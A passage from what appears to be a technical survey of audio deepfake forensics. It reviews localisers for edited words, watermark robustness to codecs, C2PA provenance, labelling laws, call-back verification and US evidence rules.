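Tseng, Fursule and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, made a harder collection with 12 languages and five generation systems. On its English part, a localiser trained on PartialSpoof had an average EER of 46.12%. The researchers then trained localisers on all five systems, or on four with one left out:

| System tested | EER when included in training | EER when left out |
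|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 4.62% | 37.73% |
| VoiceCraft | 17.05% | 22.33% |
| SSR-Speech | 14.94% | 20.03% |
| VoiceCraft-X | 1.16% | 18.58% |
| XTTS | 0.78% | 14.65% |

Training a localiser on edits from four systems did not prepare it for edits from a fifth. Changing the language had less effect. A localiser trained only on English XTTS edits had an EER below 2% in nine of the other 11 languages, though its EER reached 14.81% in Chinese. The length of an edit can also matter. A localiser trained on English files with several short edits had an EER of 5.86% on Spanish files of the same kind, but 27.48% on Spanish files with one longer edit.

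### Deletions

A localiser can have a low average error over a collection and still handle one kind of edit badly. In *Towards Robust Partial-Edit Deepfake Localization*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) sorted PartialEdit's VoiceCraft and SSR-Speech files by what each edit did to the sentence. The localiser they used, by Mao and colleagues, had an overall EER of 2.23% with 160-millisecond frames and WavLM as its encoder.

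They also report the F1 score for altered frames, which combines precision P, the share of marked frames that are really altered, with recall R, the share of altered frames that the localiser marks:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a localiser marks 25 frames of the ten-second file, and 18 of them belong to the 20 frames of "stole". Precision is 72%, recall is 90%, and F1 is 80%. A localiser that marked nothing would be right about 96% of the frames, but its F1 would be zero. The scores with WavLM were as follows:

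| Edit | F1, VoiceCraft | F1, SSR-Speech |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 98.86% | 93.20% |
| Substitution | 99.10% | 93.52% |
| Insertion | 98.63% | 89.44% |
| Deletion | 96.42% | 79.15% |

Deletions may leave little to find. If somebody removes a 0.4-second "not" from ten seconds of speech, the only evidence is the join and whatever the editor regenerated around it. VoiceCraft regenerates up to 0.14 seconds on each side, which touches at most three frames of 160 milliseconds. With so few altered frames, a single error lowers a localiser's score considerably. If it marks both frames of a two-frame altered stretch and one genuine neighbour, its F1 is 80%.

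Short altered stretches cannot be the whole explanation, because the EER also rose, and it does not depend on how many frames are altered. With another encoder, XLS-R, the EER was 3.74% for substitutions made with SSR-Speech and 10.38% for deletions. Fursule and colleagues name several possible causes, including the length of the edit, the smoothness of the join and traces specific to each editor, but their study doesn't separate them. PartialEdit is also poorly suited to studying deletions, because it probably contains few of them. Its developers asked a language model to replace words, and Fursule and colleagues identified deletions afterwards by comparing transcripts. The type of edit explained only about 1% of the variation in scores between files.

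*Unifying Speech Editing Detection and Content Localization via Prior-Enhanced Audio LLMs* (Xue, Chai and colleagues, 2026) introduces AiEdit, a collection that includes deliberate deletions. The paper argues that frame labels are unsuitable for deletions because no frame holds the deleted content. Its system is an audio-language model that outputs a sentence giving the type of edit and the words affected. The model detected edited files, including those with deletions, with an EER of 8.37%. Without hints from an ordinary frame-level localiser, the EER was 35.80%, so the model still needed the acoustic evidence. It infers deleted words from the rest of the sentence. These inferred words may help an examiner decide where to look, but they are not a record of what the speaker said.

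### Which tool altered which stretch

A recording can contain several edits made with different tools. Deepfake diarisation divides it into genuine and altered stretches and groups the altered ones by the tool that made them. The name comes from speaker diarisation, which works out who spoke when. If a podcast producer repaired one word and a forger later replaced another, finding two different tools might show that the file was edited twice.

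*Spoof Diarization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defined the task of finding the fake parts of a recording and grouping them by the tool that made them, and tested a first system on the PartialSpoof dataset. One network classifies each frame as genuine or fake. Another computes a vector for each frame, and the software repeatedly merges the most similar groups of vectors until the right number of groups remains. The system separates the output of different tools but does not identify the tools.

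The error for a tool is the time wrongly assigned to it plus the time missed, divided by all the time that either the system or the correct labels assign to it. If a tool made the sound from 4.0 to 4.4 seconds and the system assigns it 4.1 to 4.5, the error is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. The best localising version had an average error of 11.98% for tools in its training data and 49.02% for other tools. The higher figure is more relevant because a forger's tool may well be new to the system. The test was easier than a real case because the researchers told the system how many groups to form, used one speaker per file, and left pauses out of the scoring.

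### From studio speech to a noisy conversation

PartialSpoof and PartialEdit consist of short studio recordings of one person reading aloud. The English recordings in SPADE include spontaneous speech. Localisers trained and tested on a single editor had EERs of 14.78% for VoiceCraft and 12.23% for SSR-Speech in SPADE, compared with 3.80% and 3.57% in PartialEdit. The edits also differ, so the recordings may not explain the whole gap.

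Tseng and colleagues measured the effect of noise directly, with localisers trained on clean speech:

| Test recordings | EER, XTTS | EER, VoiceCraft-X |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.31% | 0.65% |
| Speech 100 times as powerful as the noise | 4.25% | 18.63% |
| Speech 10 times as powerful as the noise | 10.37% | 27.91% |
| Added room echo | 6.43% | 29.26% |

Training on more languages or more generation systems did not reliably help. Training on noisy speech might help, as it did for whole-file detectors, but these experiments did not include it.

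Conversations add difficulties that none of these tests cover. The voice and its distance from the microphone change whenever a different person speaks, and a localiser that looks for abrupt changes may mark those moments as edits. People also talk over one another. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists LENS-DF, a collection of long, noisy recordings, but describes speech with several speakers and several edits as an open problem.

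An altered word is harder to find in a longer recording. An hour of speech has 180,000 frames of 20 milliseconds. Even if the 2.77% error rate from PartialEdit held, a localiser would wrongly mark about 5,000 of them, or 100 seconds of genuine speech, while looking for a word that lasts 0.4 seconds.

### Edits made in a VAE's latent space

PartialSpoof includes speech from A17, the VAE-based converter in ASVspoof 2019. Removing the files that contain A17 speech lowered the error rate only a little, and speech from A15, a converter with a WaveNet vocoder, was the hardest to locate. But A17 produced whole recordings, and software later cut pieces from them, so these results apply to spliced VAE output and not to speech altered by editing latent vectors.

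One of AiEdit's six editors, Ming-UniAudio, generates VAE latent vectors for the edited sentence. But Xue and colleagues used that editor for both training and testing, so their results don't show how well a localiser would work on speech from a VAE-based editor it wasn't trained on. PartialEdit's four editors all use a neural codec instead of a VAE.

The codec results still suggest that a VAE may mislead a localiser trained on pasted words, because its decoder also rebuilds the whole clip and leaves traces in every frame. Editors such as AuK go further and generate all the latent vectors anew, so "stole" and the words around it come from the same network in the same pass. There may then be no acoustic difference between them for a localiser to find.

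## Watermarks, provenance records and checks outside the audio

Detectors and localisers rely on traces that a generator leaves by accident. Developers can also add an audio watermark, an inaudible signal that software can later recognise even in speech that is otherwise indistinguishable from a recording.

### How AudioSeal marks and finds speech

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, a watermarking method for finding synthetic speech inside longer recordings. It uses two networks. The first, called the generator although it produces no speech, takes a waveform s and computes a faint waveform δ of the same length. The marked recording is s + δ. The second network, the detector, takes any recording and gives a probability that the watermark is present at each of the 16,000 measurements in a second.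 It does not need the unmarked original.

The two networks train together, and one part of the loss keeps the watermark inaudible. A loud sound hides a quieter one at the same time and frequency, so training penalises the watermark most where it is loudest relative to the speech. In a listening test, marked speech scored 77 out of 100 and the originals 80, a difference within the margin of error.

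Another part teaches the detector to locate the watermark. In each one-second training clip, the software picks five stretches of a tenth of a second and usually removes the watermark from them, for example by restoring the original sound. The detector then has to judge every measurement separately:

L = −(1/T) Σ [yₜ ln dₜ + (1 − yₜ) ln(1 − dₜ)]

T is the number of measurements, dₜ is the detector's probability at measurement t, and yₜ is 1 where the watermark is present and 0 elsewhere. A marked measurement adds 0.11 to the sum if the detector gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. Training also adds noise, echo and other distortions so that the networks learn a watermark that survives them.

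Suppose an editing program marks only the word "stole" in ten seconds of the politician's speech. The detector's output is close to 1 for the 0.4 seconds the word lasts and close to 0 for the rest. By default, AudioSeal flags a file when the average output exceeds 0.5. The average here is about 0.04, so only the moment-by-moment output reveals the word. When San Roman and colleagues marked one second in ten, the overlap between the stretch AudioSeal found and the marked stretch was 99% of the total time the two covered. The figure was 35% for WavMark, an earlier watermark that works in one-second windows. AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 labels, which a company can use to identify the version of its model that produced a clip.

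In a test on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips, the detector was always right when the audio was unprocessed or compressed as MP3 or AAC. It was 98% accurate on clips passed through the EnCodec neural codec, 61% accurate after one strong filter, and 96% accurate on average across all the tests. These figures somewhat overstate how accurate it would be in practice, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each kind of processing, which a user can't do without knowing how a file was processed.

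San Roman and colleagues also tested how well AudioSeal and an ordinary classifier could distinguish speech partly regenerated by Voicebox from real speech that had only passed through a vocoder. When Voicebox had regenerated 30% of a recording, the classifier was right 70% of the time and AudioSeal was right every time. A watermark therefore avoids detectors' errors on resynthesised speech, but it worked here only because the researchers had marked every Voicebox clip beforehand.

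### What compression, echo and neural codecs do to a watermark

In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested four watermarks against 20 kinds of processing, using speech, music and environmental sounds. The table gives the share of clips from which software could still read the whole message after processing that was audible but acceptable to listeners.

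| Watermark | Room echo | MP3 | EnCodec | DAC neural codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 22% | 92% | 65% | 0% |
| AudioSeal, retrained on such processing | 41% | At least 99% | 79% | 0% |
| Timbre | 57% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| WavMark | 73% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| SilentCipher | 45% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

The echo column is the closest this test comes to re-recording a clip from a loudspeaker, though re-recording also adds the effects of the loudspeaker and a second microphone. The results for neural codecs arise because a codec saves space by discarding what people can't hear, which is where a watermark hides its information. Özer and colleagues expect that if both techniques keep improving, codecs will end up removing the watermarks.

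Reading a whole message is a strict test because one wrong bit counts as failure. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) also measured how often AudioSeal's detector detected the watermark at all in 2,000 speech clips. It detected the watermark in every clip after MP3, AAC or a single pass through EnCodec at a high bitrate, but in 11% after four passes through EnCodec. The rate was 55% to 91% after DAC, depending on the setting, and 0% after another codec, TiCodec. They could also read the whole message in 48% to 90% of clips after DAC, compared with 0% in the earlier test. The two studies used different recordings and sampling rates, so neither gives a general figure for DAC.

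Brulec and colleagues' own watermark, DeltaMark, is a shift in latent space, like Hsu and colleagues' speaker shifts. It moves EnCodec's latent vectors by a perturbation that depends only on the message, and EnCodec's decoder turns the result into sound. Training finds directions that the codec treats as part of the signal. After a pass through EnCodec at a high bitrate, about 46% of the learned shift remained, compared with 24% of a random shift of the same size. The detector found DeltaMark in 89% of clips after four passes, but in 7% after TiCodec. Speech marked with DeltaMark also sounds worse than speech marked with AudioSeal, with a PESQ score of 3.32 compared with 4.48, mostly because the whole recording has to pass through EnCodec.

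Codecs can also cause false alarms. According to *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026), AudioSeal, at its usual threshold, wrongly flags a large share of unmarked audio that has passed through some codecs. In Brulec and colleagues' tests, its false alarm rate rose to 7.6% at EnCodec's lowest bitrate. A phone company that treated every detected watermark as proof of a clone would block some honest callers.

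*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a system for phone calls that detected 93% of watermarked speech under clean conditions, with a 1% false alarm rate. It tolerated common call distortions and high-quality codecs, but heavy filtering and compression weakened it considerably. San Roman and colleagues found that deliberate attacks can also remove a watermark, and do so more easily the more the attacker knows about the system.

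### Marking real recordings

Watermarks help detect synthetic speech only if the forger's tool adds them. Suppose that 60% of fakes come from tools that mark their output, that the detector still finds 90% of those marks, and that it never flags a real recording. It would then catch 54 of every 100 fakes. If it finds no watermark in a recording that was equally likely to be real or fake, there is still about a 32% chance that the recording is fake. Finding a watermark shows that a particular tool probably produced or processed the sound. It doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive, since a podcaster who used the same tool to correct a word would leave the same mark.

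Publishers can instead mark or sign real recordings before anyone can alter them, so that detection doesn't depend on which tool a forger uses. The simplest method uses a cryptographic hash, which is a short number computed from a file. Changing even one measurement in the file changes the hash. If a broadcaster publishes a hash for each second of the politician's speech, anyone can find the second in which "stole" replaced "won". But the hashes can't be used to recover the original word, and saving the file as an MP3 changes all of them.

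*Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* (Özer, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to hide a compressed copy of a recording inside the recording itself. One of the codecs reduces speech to 980 bits per second. The software writes these bits into the last binary digit of each measurement, where they make almost no audible difference. At 16,000 measurements per second, the file can hold 15 copies of each second's data, spread throughout. An edit destroys some copies, but a majority vote over the rest recovers the data, which the decoder turns into a rough version of the original. An examiner can compare this version with the suspect file to find where they differ, and can hear that the politician had said "won".

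The hidden copy survived every edit tested without a bit error. Deciding whether a file had been edited was harder, because even a genuine recording differs somewhat from its rough copy. With the two better codecs, the equal error rate (EER) was 8% to 11% for replaced words and 17% to 19% for deleted or inserted ones. The tests included no compression or noise, and ordinary compression would probably scramble the last digits that hold the copy.

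A scheme for verifying real recordings should ignore harmless compression but detect a changed word, and *SpeechVerifier* (2025) argues that earlier methods did not do both without outside records. In *MerkleSpeech* (2026), the publisher computes a fingerprint for each chunk of speech, combines the fingerprints into a single number and signs it. A watermark holds a pointer to the signed record. The watermark survives common processing and shows where a clip came from, while the fingerprints are used to check each chunk strictly. A listener can therefore verify a short quotation without having the full speech.

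Signing also exposes edits made without synthetic speech, such as cutting "I never said" from the start of a sentence, because the shortened file no longer matches the one the publisher signed.

### What a C2PA record proves

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for signed records of a file's history, which it calls Content Credentials. Each record contains statements about the file, called assertions, such as when someone created it and with what software. A claim ties the assertions together, and a digital signature on the claim identifies the signer. One assertion must contain a hash of the content, so if someone later changes the file, it no longer matches the record.

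If a producer replaces a word in a signed interview, compliant software adds a new record that refers to the old one. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) gives an example in which software records that AI replaced a vocal phrase between seconds 68 and 72. A localiser has to estimate such times from the sound. But C2PA lets software omit the times, because some editing tools do not work on clearly defined stretches.

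A valid record shows that the file has not changed since it was signed and that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. With a trusted time-stamp, it also shows that the file existed by a certain time. The record does not show that its assertions are true. C2PA (2025) states this and describes the standard as a complement to fact-checking and deepfake detection. For example, a recorder could correctly sign the sound of a cloned voice coming from a loudspeaker.

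A missing provenance record proves very little, since most recordings never had one and converting a file can remove it. The absence is informative when a broadcaster signs everything it publishes and a clip with its logo has no signature.

Signing at capture is more developed for pictures than for sound. Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) mentions Google's Pixel 10, which adds provenance information to photos, and a Sony video camera for journalists. C2PA says version 2.3 of its standard added support for live video and the OGG Vorbis audio format.

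### Laws that require marking

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) says that providers that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* gives 2 February 2027 as the date for making watermark detection work across systems. The duties apply to companies that offer AI systems, including those that build on someone else's model.

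Those who use AI to make a deepfake must also label it clearly. In June 2026, the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out how to comply. The code is voluntary (IDPC, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026) and calls for several layers of marking (Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*). Using several layers makes sense for audio because a codec can destroy a watermark and a file conversion can remove a signed record.

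China's labelling measures, in effect since 1 September 2025, require synthetic speech that could mislead the public to carry an audible cue and a label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata label. A provider may omit the audible cue if a user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must keep a log. India's IT Rules, as amended in February 2026, require services that create synthetic audio to put a spoken disclosure at the start and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the service. The Indian rules exempt routine editing that does not mislead.

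These laws should increase the share of synthetic speech that carries a mark. But they can do little about copies of open models, such as VibeVoice, that people have already downloaded, and a forger has no reason to obey a labelling rule.

### Checks that do not depend on the sound

A person who gets a suspicious call can hang up and ring back on a number they already had, rather than one given in the call or a message. A forger can clone a voice and fake the number on the screen, as in the Biden robocall, but usually cannot answer the real person's phone.

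*CallShield* (2026) describes an automatic version for calls between people who have set it up in advance. Their devices share a secret key. One device sends a challenge, and the other uses the key to produce an answer, which it hides in the live speech as a watermark. Authentication succeeded in 99.2% of attempts on clean speech and in over 95% under common distortions, and no unauthorised caller got through. Because the check only tests for the key, a thief with an unlocked phone might still pass.

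Finding the original is often the most useful way to check a recording. The original file may be longer and may still have its creation date, and comparing it with the disputed copy can expose an edit, as in the British custody case. Investigators also need the chain of custody, a log of everyone who has held the file and what they did with it. If an examiner computes a hash on receiving the file, anyone can later check whether it has changed since.

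Phone records can show whether two people spoke at the alleged time and for how long, but not what they said. They also can't rule out an in-person meeting or a call through an app. Witnesses and other recordings can fill some of these gaps. Several hundred people may have heard the politician say "I won the election", and some probably filmed it.

### Disputed recordings in court

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a recording in a US federal court needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. A witness who knows the speaker's voice can supply that evidence. A good clone could pass such a test, since listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment usually took a clone for the real speaker.

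The committee responsible for the rules has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), but decided in 2025 to hold it in reserve. A party alleging a deepfake would first have to show that a jury could reasonably find the recording fabricated. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. Tesla's argument that Elon Musk is a frequent target of deepfakes would probably fail at the first step, because it was not specific to the recording at issue.

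The federal judiciary released another proposal, Rule 707, for public comment in August 2025. It would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. A detector's score seems to be evidence of this kind, so a lawyer with only a percentage from a website would have to show that the method was reliable for that sort of recording.

### Three fakes compared

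Suppose a forger phones the campaign treasurer in the politician's cloned voice and asks for a transfer of money. Another forger publishes an invented conversation in which the politician and an aide discuss changing the count. A third replaces "won" with "stole" in the recorded speech. The measures would have helped to different degrees:

| Measure | Cloned phone call | Invented conversation | One-word edit |
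|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark added by the forger's tool | Could trigger a warning during the call, if it survives compression | Could mark the whole file as synthetic | Could mark "stole", or the whole clip if the tool rebuilds it |
| Hash or watermark on the real recording | Nothing, as there is no real recording | Nothing, for the same reason | A mismatch, and with a hidden copy the word "won" |
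| C2PA record | Nothing on an ordinary call | Probably no record, which proves little | A valid record on the original and none on the altered copy |
| Calling the politician | Exposes the fraud before the money moves | A denial, which may be false | A denial, which may be false |
| Phone records | Can help to trace the caller afterwards | Can contradict an alleged phone call | Nothing |
| Witnesses and other recordings | Someone with the politician at the time | The aide, if the aide is a real person | The audience and their phones |

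The treasurer can stop the phone fraud with one call and no special software. The edit is the hardest of the three to hear, but comparing the recording with a signed original or a spectator's video could reveal it.

An invented conversation is the hardest kind of falsified recording to disprove, because no original exists to compare it with and both supposed speakers have an interest in denying it. In the Pikesville case, which posed the same problem, detectives made progress by tracing the email account used to send the file.
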